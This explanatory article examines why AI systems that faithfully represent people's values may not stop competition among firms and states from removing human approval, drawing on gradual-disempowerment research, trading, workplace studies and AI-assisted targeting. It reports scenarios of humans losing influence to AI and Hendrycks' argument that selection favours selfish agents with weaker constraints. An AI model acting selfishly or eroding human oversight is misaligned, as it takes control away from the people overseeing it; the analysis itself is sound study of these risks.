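# Why AI systems that represent people's values do not by themselves stop competition from pushing decisions to AI

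## AI systems that represent people's values, and the claim that they leave competition untouched

Pluralistic alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reflect many people's differing values instead of one averaged set. It is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most work on pluralistic alignment concerns large language models, which produce text in response to requests and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Firms and public agencies also use these models as agents that carry out tasks in many steps through other software.

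An AI system is value-representative if its outputs or actions reflect the values of the people it serves, including where those people disagree. One argument, which draws on recent writing about AI risk, is that even perfect systems of this kind would not remove the danger posed by competition among firms and states. If those that hand decisions to AI do better than those that keep people in charge, decisions will keep moving to AI, and people will gradually lose influence over the economy and the state.

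### Three forms of pluralism

Developers commonly adjust a language model by asking people to compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argued that the disagreement is worth keeping and defined three ways a model could keep it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, use the same three definitions and apply them to the made-up question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

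Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the street question, an Overton-pluralistic model would present three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access. Somebody has to decide which answers to include, and if they decide badly, the model will present weak positions as equal to strong ones.

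A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular viewpoint when a user asks it to. If the user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should apply that priority consistently when it answers the street question. A changed answer is not enough to show that the model has represented the viewpoint, because it may have produced a stereotype of the group instead of what its members think.

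Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of opinion. Suppose that 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that answers the question many times should then give the three answers in those proportions. In symbols, for a question x, an answer y and a group of people g:

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

A model can match a whole population well and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour some option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

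In one survey of 70 works, only 29 both stated a pluralistic aim and measured success against a defined group of real people. Because a work can count more than once, those 29 yield 38 entries in the survey's classification: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that many researchers have assessed how models depart from human values, but few have tried to train a model to match the distribution of values in a population. Sorensen and colleagues had already reported early evidence that standard alignment methods make the match worse. Perfect representation is an assumption, and the argument about competition grants it to ask what danger would remain.

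### Opinions, wishes and interests

Pluralism also depends on what the AI system represents. A chatbot can represent residents' opinions about car-free streets in an answer. A routing system can represent the wishes of one principal, the person or group it acts for, such as a delivery company that wants its vans to cross the city as fast as the rules allow. A system that decides which streets close at which hours can act in ways that represent the interests of many people, including shopkeepers, residents and drivers, most of whom never gave it an instruction.

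Overton and distributional pluralism mostly concern the opinions a model expresses in its answers. Steerable pluralism can serve a single principal. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies it to organisations, so that a model faithfully adopts one organisation's decision policy. This is close to intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. Work on how AI systems should represent people's interests in their actions is less settled. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats pluralistic alignment as one agent acting for several principals, and lists competing ways to combine their claims, such as giving priority to the worst off or looking for principles that all could accept.

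The difference matters for competition. A chatbot that accurately reports every opinion about car-free streets gives residents no control over the delivery company's vans. A routing system that faithfully follows the company's policy also follows it on how much human checking to keep. By contrast, a system that gives weight to outsiders' interests when it acts could work against its deployer, the firm, agency or person that puts it to work and sets its task.

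### Who approves, who can veto and who reviews

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision without a person approving it first. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, can keep a human in the loop by requiring a loan officer to approve each loan before it is paid out. The bank can instead let the system grant loans within preset limits while a supervisor watches and can stop it in real time. The supervisor also checks a sample of the loans afterwards. In the terms of *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for security software, this supervisor is "on the loop". People "out of the loop" learn of the loans afterwards or not at all.

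A bank has delegated lending decisions to AI once loans go out without a loan officer's approval, even if a supervisor can still stop them. The veto helps only if the supervisor notices a bad loan in time. A later review can change the rules only for future loans.

How much a person takes part is largely separate from how good the system is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for a user, from the operator, who directs all the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to the observer. They stress that developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a setting that organisations adjust for each task and tool. Someone still has to choose that setting, even if the model understands human values.

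Human oversight can also be nominal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them. People also tend to accept a system's suggestions when they are wrong, and long use of automation weakens the skills they would need to catch the errors. Much of the evidence comes from decades of research on older forms of automation, and early studies of coding agents suggest similar effects. If these effects hold for AI agents generally, a firm's decisions can lose human judgement even if the firm never formally delegates them to AI.

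### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how widespread delegation could lead to AI slowly replacing people in the economy, culture and the state, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe involve deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of control by AI systems.

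Kulveit and colleagues observe that large societal systems serve people tolerably well today, and they name two kinds of mechanism that keep it so. People use the explicit mechanisms on purpose when they vote, choose what to buy, strike and boycott. The implicit mechanism is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and pay them wages, which the workers spend on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them reasons to educate people, consult them and avoid driving them to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit mechanism may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The closest parallel they give is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or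 similar income and so depends less on its citizens.

AI could weaken both mechanisms. If machines do the work, firms and states no longer need people, and people with less income and no labour to withhold have less influence when they buy, strike or bargain. Competition drives the replacement, because rivals eventually displace decision-makers who resist it. Losses in one area then spread to others. For example, if citizens come to live on state payments, the state gains leverage over them, so a remedy for lost wages can reduce their political influence.

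Kulveit and colleagues write that this drift can occur even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals, so methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient".

The thesis rests more on mechanisms and historical parallels than on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for metrics of human influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Delegating decisions also differs from losing power, since people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the objectives, rules and authority behind those decisions. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which would also require people to lose every realistic means of restoring their influence.

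### The claim in steps

For value-representative AI systems, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that every AI system perfectly represents the values of the people it serves, including their disagreements.
2. The deployer still decides whether a person must approve a decision before it takes effect.
3. In many fields, a firm or state that drops this approval gains speed, lower costs or better results over rivals that keep it.
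4. Rivals that keep the approval lose customers, money or security. Some of them drop it too, and the rest shrink or fail.
5. People's influence over firms and states rests in large part on the fact that firms and states need human work and judgement.
6. Representing people's values in an AI system neither removes the advantage of dropping approval nor restores the need for people.

Conclusion: value-representative AI systems, even perfect ones, do not by themselves stop people from losing influence step by step.

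The fourth step describes selection, in which competitors that follow a certain practice grow and others shrink, whatever anyone intends. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of companies that would prefer to keep their employees but must replace them to stay competitive with more automated firms. It predicts this pressure even where AI systems are robustly aligned with their users, and proposes using law to protect human participation.

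The words "by themselves" leave room for laws, customers or agreements between rivals to keep people in charge, perhaps with the help of AI systems that represent people well. Whether dropping human approval gives an advantage is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a trading desk and a hospital. The deployer may also not fully control the approval rule if an AI system that represents many people's interests can refuse the role its deployer gives it. And a person might keep influence through an AI delegate that serves them faithfully, a remedy that Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals and other writers dispute.

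### Where the argument comes from

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the most abstract version of the general argument. It argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that each AI system may satisfy its specification while the group they form does not. If researchers then align the group, the same problem returns when the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives.

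Großmann supports this with experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, Shen and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, using models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, a set of principles written by its developer, Anthropic. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a default opinion and found that conformity could drive a whole population to the opposite one. Großmann concedes that no such study establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This hardly matters for the logical point that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole, since a single possible case is enough to show it. But the claim about competition also requires the failure to be likely.

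Some writers expect people and institutions to keep mediating what AI does, as they have with other technologies. Großmann agrees that they mediate it, but replies that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take a related but more hopeful position in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that an AI system that perfectly follows the organisation operating it can still do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. They propose aligning the institutions as well, using richer descriptions of what people value than a list of preferences.

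These writers make a general argument about alignment, and applying it to pluralistic alignment is an inference. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) does argue that pluralistic outputs are insufficient, but on the different ground that a model can offer many answers while its developers have already fixed the categories in which people may disagree.

The claim that these systems leave competition untouched is stronger for some of them than for others. Kulveit and colleagues write about systems that follow their designers' intentions, and Edelman and colleagues about systems that follow their operators or users. Their arguments apply directly to a chatbot that reports opinions or an agent that serves one firm, but not to an AI system that gives weight to everyone its actions affect, because that system may decline to do what its deployer wants. The claim holds for such a system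 only if deployers who use it lose out to deployers who use more obedient ones.

Good alignment might even encourage organisations to delegate decisions to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) conjectures that they will prefer to hand over decisions that divide their staff, such as how to trade safety against speed, because an aligned system rules out some options in advance and spares them the negotiation. Over time they may lose the ability to settle such conflicts themselves.

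In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues against sharply separating the values in a system from the pressures around it. LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: a formal objective that misses the real goal, information that people lack about the system, and disagreement over whose interests count. Predictive policing software has all three problems. It is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have already patrolled. It therefore sends more police to the same districts, whose residents have the least access to ways to correct it.

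LaCroix concludes that pluralistic alignment is a matter of governance. A system can suit the companies that build and use it and still fail the people it affects, so alignment depends on who sets its objectives, who can inspect it and who can contest its use. On this view, alignment includes regulators, audits, liability rules and public consultation, as well as the question of whether a given system should exist at all.

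On this reading, a deployer who alone decides whether people get to approve decisions has not achieved pluralistic alignment, whatever answers the model gives. Sorensen and colleagues define pluralism as a property of models, and the argument from competition still applies to pluralism in that sense. If pluralism also includes institutions with authority over deployment, the conclusion no longer follows directly. Competition then puts pressure on the institutions, because they may slow down the firms and states that accept them. LaCroix expects fair procedures to reduce conflict over authority but not to fix poor objectives or opaque systems, and says little about rivalry between those who adopt such procedures and those who do not.

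## How competition between firms takes people out of decisions

The claim that firms fall behind by keeping people in charge depends on a chain of events. Suppose again that a bank's loan officer must approve each loan an AI system recommends. The bank has to pay the officer, and applicants wait an extra day. Decisions also become less accurate if the officer tends to overrule the system when it is right. A rival bank drops the check, answers applicants within a minute, and charges slightly lower interest. Some borrowers move to the rival, and investors put money into it because its costs are lower. The first bank then drops the check too. Over the next few years it stops training loan officers, and those who remain lose practice. If it later wants people to decide again, it has to rebuild a department while its rivals continue to answer applicants within a minute.

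Any of these steps can fail. The officer may catch errors that would cost the bank more than their salary, borrowers may not mind waiting a day, and a slower bank may still survive for decades.

### Four incentives and an argument from evolution

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for firms to take people out of decisions. The most direct is competitive pressure. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource use, so a firm that keeps strict human oversight would fall behind firms that give up control.

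AI systems are also easier to scale than human experts. A firm needs years to train an expert and cannot copy one, but it can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that depend on few people. Requiring people to approve every decision removes much of this benefit, because a bank whose loan officers check every loan needs twice as many of them to double its lending.

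Gaps in regulation add to the advantage of using AI. Employers must pay at least the minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, while using AI systems involves few equivalent costs. A firm could therefore gain by replacing a person with an AI system that works no better.

The last incentive is falling investment in human skill, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and firms have less reason to train them. This expectation can move the task to AI before AI can do it well. Of the four incentives, only competitive pressure in its strict form depends on AI making better or faster decisions than people.

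Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection does not need genes. It operates in any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: the members of the population differ.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

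Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different agents and base new ones on old ones or on a rival's successful design, and users adopt some agents far more than others.

In a hypothetical story from Hendrycks, people at first check an agent's work carefully. After months or years in which the agent needs no correction, the firm removes the checks to be more efficient. Managers who used to describe each advertisement in detail now just ask for a new campaign, and they give the agent access to bank accounts to carry out its plans. Rivals outcompete the firms that resist. Hendrycks adds that competition favours agents with weaker constraints, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

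That last claim is about selection among AI agents, which spreads selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at people's expense. The argument about delegation is about selection among firms, where the practice of deciding without human approval spreads. This can happen even if the agents are not selfish. For example, a bank can drop the loan officer's check because its AI system is loyal and competent.

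### What a person's approval costs

In software, approval takes time. AI agents write code faster than developers can read it, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck.

Whether human approval also reduces accuracy depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread within them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

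*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that this average combines very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives the example of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The people could not tell well enough when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

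Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the work for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The AI outperformed people mainly on tasks that involve a decision, and the two performed about equally on tasks that involve creating something.

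These results support the first step of the argument where AI already makes better decisions than people do. A bank whose AI judges loans better than its loan officers would lend more accurately if the officers no longer had the final say. Where people are still better, the evidence suggests that a firm makes worse decisions when it drops human approval.

The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The 2026 comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments also measured average performance on a task, but firms often have approval rules because of rare and very expensive errors, which an average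 may not show.

People and AI also did better together when they handled separate parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. If it holds, a firm may be able to keep people involved without doing worse by giving them the parts they do better. But this is different from requiring people to approve every decision, and their part may shrink as AI improves.

### Trading at machine speed

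In electronic trading, firms took people out of individual decisions long before language models existed, and economists have measured the race for speed that followed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is briefly out of date, and a fast enough trader can profit from the difference.

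The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so nobody could have approved such a trade in time even in 2005. The profit on each opportunity hardly changed over those years, but competition raised the speed a firm needed to win it. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable too slow.

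Budish and colleagues describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by being faster than its rivals, but all the firms would earn more if none of them paid for speed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the race more directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used the London Stock Exchange's record of messages for 43 trading days in 2015, which includes the attempts that arrived too late. For an average stock among the hundred largest companies, firms raced each other about once a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average prize was only about £2, but across the world's stock markets the prizes totaled around $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

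The traders' values made little difference here. A firm that disliked the race had to join it or give up that kind of trading, and an algorithm that perfectly reflected its owner's values would have needed to be just as fast.

People still write the trading algorithms, set limits on what the algorithms may do and can halt them, which puts people "on the loop". But their ability to step in is limited. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A competitor took it over the following year, so competition can also eliminate firms that delegate carelessly.

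Trading is an extreme case, however. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive gets all of the profit and the second gets nothing. Budish and colleagues blame this rule for the race for speed, and propose that exchanges collect orders and match them together at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. In most markets, a slightly slower firm loses only some of its customers. A bank that takes a day to approve a loan still lends to people who value its branch, its advice or its lower fees. Trading is evidence that competition can remove human approval from an entire class of decisions, but not of how quickly this happens when slower firms lose only part of their business.

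### How much firms delegate in 2026

Software developers have gone further than most other workers in handing tasks to AI. Google says AI now writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft, a rival, put the figure for some projects at 20% to 30% in April 2025, and that Meta, another rival, wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. Such a target shows that managers expect an advantage, but it does not show that they have measured one.

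Google's developers still review the code that AI writes, and the company has delegated much more of the writing than of the approval. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google concluded that AI had automated some parts of its AI research, but that people remained involved and the research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

Google's account of the benefit has since shifted. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, since AI can contribute a great deal while people direct it. But if Google's managers come to believe that the gains are large, they will think they lose more by keeping the remaining human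 steps.

The best recent evidence from outside technology companies is *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. At the investment firm MFS, AI drafts proposals to new clients, and a person with the relevant expertise has to check them. An insurer, called Epsilon in the study, wants AI to gather information about a property so that its field agents can review that information instead of searching for it. In both cases a person still decides, but based on material that an AI system has selected.

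Some firms limited what the AI could do. One technology company uses a language model to sort customers' questions, but a conventional program sends a fixed reply because the company could not predict what the model would write. AI agents, which can take actions rather than only answer questions, reached these companies near the end of the study. Armstrong and Shah regard them as a modest extension of older software that automated routine clicks, and they think people remain essential in most high-stakes tasks.

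The study also found that companies used the technology in very different ways, and concluded that managers have real discretion over it. This counts against the idea that competition dictates a single way of working, at least so far. But companies usually differ in the early years of any technology, before the market has rewarded some choices and punished others. Most of these companies were still experimenting, and the study covered large, established employers, so it left out new firms that start with very few staff.

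### Whether firms can go back

The last step is the loss of human skill, which determines whether a firm can reverse its choice. Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. Some uses lowered them, while others needed as much expertise as before or more. One financial company worried that its staff worked together less because people could ask an AI tool instead of a colleague.

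Medicine offers a more direct measurement. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If AI caused the drop, the doctors lost skill within months.

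Whole professions change more slowly. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. The schools kept training them, so the prediction did not by itself cause the loss of skill that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If the schools had stopped, hospitals would have lost specialists they still rely on ten years later. A firm or profession that loses its expertise can take many years to rebuild it, because new specialists learn from older ones.

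### How strong selection between firms is

A firm may survive even if human approval puts it at a disadvantage. In *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson (2011) reviewed research on how much output firms and factories get from the same inputs. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. About 60% to 80% of a producer's lead or lag in one year remains the next. More productive firms are more likely to survive and grow, but many inefficient firms stay in business.

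A formula that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation, helps to separate two ways in which human approval could disappear. Let z be the share of its decisions that a firm leaves to people, and let w be the factor by which the firm grows over some period. If larger firms count for more in the averages, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection in the strict sense, and it is negative if firms that leave more decisions to people grow more slowly. The second term covers changes inside firms, such as when the first bank drops its check because its rival did. The equation is true of any population, so it does not show how large either term is.

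Selection in the strict sense can be slow. Suppose firms that require human approval for decisions hold half of a market and the other firms grow 2% a year faster. After ten years, the firms with human approval still have about 45% of the market. If the others grow 20% a year faster, that share falls to about 14%. So people would have decades to respond if the advantage were small, but only a few years if it were very large.

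Changes inside firms can happen faster. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson compared local markets for ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too soon to travel far. Where builders could easily switch between many nearby plants, the plants were more productive on average and differed less in productivity. Syverson attributed this to selection, because inefficient plants struggle to survive in such markets. Backus (2020) tested that explanation in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* and found no sign that selection was stronger in more competitive markets. Instead, competition seemed to make the plants themselves more productive.

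If the same holds for delegation, most firms will drop human approval because their managers decide to, and few will go out of business because they kept it. The managers may be responding to a real threat, or they may be imitating rivals because of a mistaken view of what those rivals gain. In either case, managers and owners have more choice than the idea of survival of the fittest suggests.

These studies may understate the pressure from competition because the firms they describe all depended on people. A rival that delegates most of its decisions to AI could gain a larger lead than any in the historical record. Firms that survive at low productivity also usually have another advantage, such as a good location or loyal customers. A bank with such an advantage could use it to pay for its loan officers, but it would then have less money for everything else.

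### Where the pressure is weak

Liability makes errors expensive for the firm that deploys an AI system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares. If human checks cost less than the errors they prevent, the firm saves money by keeping them, and its rivals have the same reason to do so. Liability gives firms less reason to keep these checks when harm is spread over many people or hard to trace, because the firm then pays for only a small part of it.

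Trust has a similar effect when customers care who makes the decision. MFS has been in business for more than a century and sells its reputation along with its knowledge of markets. The firm was wary of AI errors that could damage clients' trust, and clients of such a firm pay partly for the expert's review. When a purchase is cheap and routine, most customers may never ask whether a person was involved.

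Firms with few competitors face less pressure. A water company that serves a whole region does not lose households to a faster rival, and patients may have only one hospital within reach. Owners can still demand lower costs, but these firms can refuse without losing customers. The example of the concrete plants suggests that how easily customers can switch matters as much as the number of firms.

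In many other tasks, people still approve AI's work because AI is unreliable, but this reason weakens as the technology improves. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) describes research published in April in which AI mostly did work of "minimally sufficient" quality and sometimes made large mistakes. The same researchers expected that by 2029 AI would succeed at most of the tasks they studied 80% to 95% of the time, at the same basic quality, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Even a system with a 95% success rate fails once in twenty attempts. A shop can accept that for product descriptions and correct mistakes when customers complain, but having a person check loans or diagnoses remains worth the cost only if that person can still recognise the one failure in twenty.

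## How rivalry between states takes people out of decisions

A bank that loses customers to a faster rival can still rely on courts to enforce its contracts, and if it fails, its staff and depositors still live under the same laws. States have no such protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes an international system with no central authority, where threats can appear unexpectedly and help from others is uncertain. States therefore guard their power relative to one another, even if none wants to dominate. A state that falls too far behind can lose territory or be conquered.

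A government may also want AI for use at home, where it depends on officials, soldiers and police officers who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could replace them, so a state can have reasons to take people out of decisions even when no rival threatens it.

### What governments gain

Kulveit and colleagues list rivalry between states first among three incentives for governments to hand decisions to AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic planning and regulation could fall behind countries that give AI systems more authority. Moving first brings an advantage in all these fields, which encourages governments to adopt AI before they know how well it works.

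Even a country without enemies would care about administrative efficiency. Officials work limited hours and apply the same rule in different ways. An AI system could handle benefit claims overnight, put a new regulation into effect almost at once and treat similar cases the same way. It may be expensive to set up but cheaper than salaried staff in the long run, so a finance ministry with a deficit has a reason to want it.

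The remaining incentive is control. AI systems that a government manages to control do not build their own power bases, take bribes or object to orders on grounds of conscience. They also make it easier to watch the population. Kulveit and colleagues expect these advantages to appeal most to governments that put stability above other values.

A benefits office that wants efficiency could accept an AI system that gives weight to what claimants need, as long as the system is fast and cheap. But a government that wants control has a reason to reject any system that gives weight to its citizens' values, since such a system might object to the same orders that a conscientious official would.

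### States that need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues think that states widened voting rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that the same need affects autocratic governments. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments, and both became democracies after about two generations.

The security forces restrain a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government that harms the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, for example to fire on a crowd. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need the consent of fewer people, and it might break up protests before they grew.

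In a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from a source such as oil and collects little tax. As a result, citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on people's work.

Norway is a reason for caution about the comparison with oil states. It has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy that taxes its citizens heavily. It had elections, courts and strong parties before it found oil, just as today's democracies have them before earning any large income from AI. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials. AI could reduce all of these needs at once, which no oil state has experienced.

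### How rivalry shapes what states become

Kulveit and colleagues draw on a 2015 theory by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He argues that over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition penalises those that decline a useful technology, which limits the paths that societies can take. Many scholars dismiss technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history whatever people want, because a close look at any invention shows people making choices about it. Dafoe accepts that such choices matter, but argues that competition constrains them at the larger scale.

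Japan is an example. Its rulers had restricted foreign contact and some technologies for more than two centuries when the United States sent steam warships into Tokyo Bay in 1853 to press the country to open its ports. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors rushed to build a modern army and industry. Japan stayed independent, but it could not keep the society its former rulers had chosen.

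Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe extended this reasoning to the internal organisation of states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). They argue that competition favours whichever form of state is effective with the technology of the time, so a form of state can spread without being good for the people who live in it. When armies needed millions of soldiers and factories needed skilled workers, rivalry gave governments a reason to invest in people. If AI does this work better, the same rivalry would give them a reason to invest in AI instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress, but warns that it may now push societies to hand functions to AI whether or not people end up better off.

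History gives this theory some support. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains why sovereign territorial states won out over other forms of organisation in Europe. Their rulers standardised weights and measures and made the economy more rational, which also made them better able to wage war. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, because governments feared that others would attack or coerce them. These findings concern institutions and the adoption of technology in general, and do not show that governments also gave up human approval of decisions.

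*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that rulers seek as many resources as they can whatever the level of outside competition, because they also compete with rivals at home. This challenges the standard account, in which outside threats drive rulers to extract more from their societies. If the same holds for AI, a government might delegate decisions to it even in a peaceful world, because removing the foreign threat would remove only some of the pressure.

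### Military decisions in the war with Iran

Armed forces long ago let machines respond on their own to attacks that arrive within seconds. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a person's approval. Most military decisions allow more time, but staff have recently become able to prepare them faster.

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the air campaign that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The software combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said Israel's forces were also using Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads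 the American command for the region, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

That is about one target every four minutes, day and night. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen a large share of the targets before the war. It also does not show how many targets the same forces would have struck without AI.

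The armed forces formally kept a human in the loop, since officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. Albergotti found no indication that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people entirely. Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into it, though the Pentagon has since barred Claude from military work. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An officer who chooses from a list of suggestions still decides, but has little chance to consider what the list leaves out.

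An earlier case shows the opposite problem, in which AI gives people something more to act on. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Shabibi also analysed the first years of AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, from December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The analysis cannot establish how much of the harm the software caused, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

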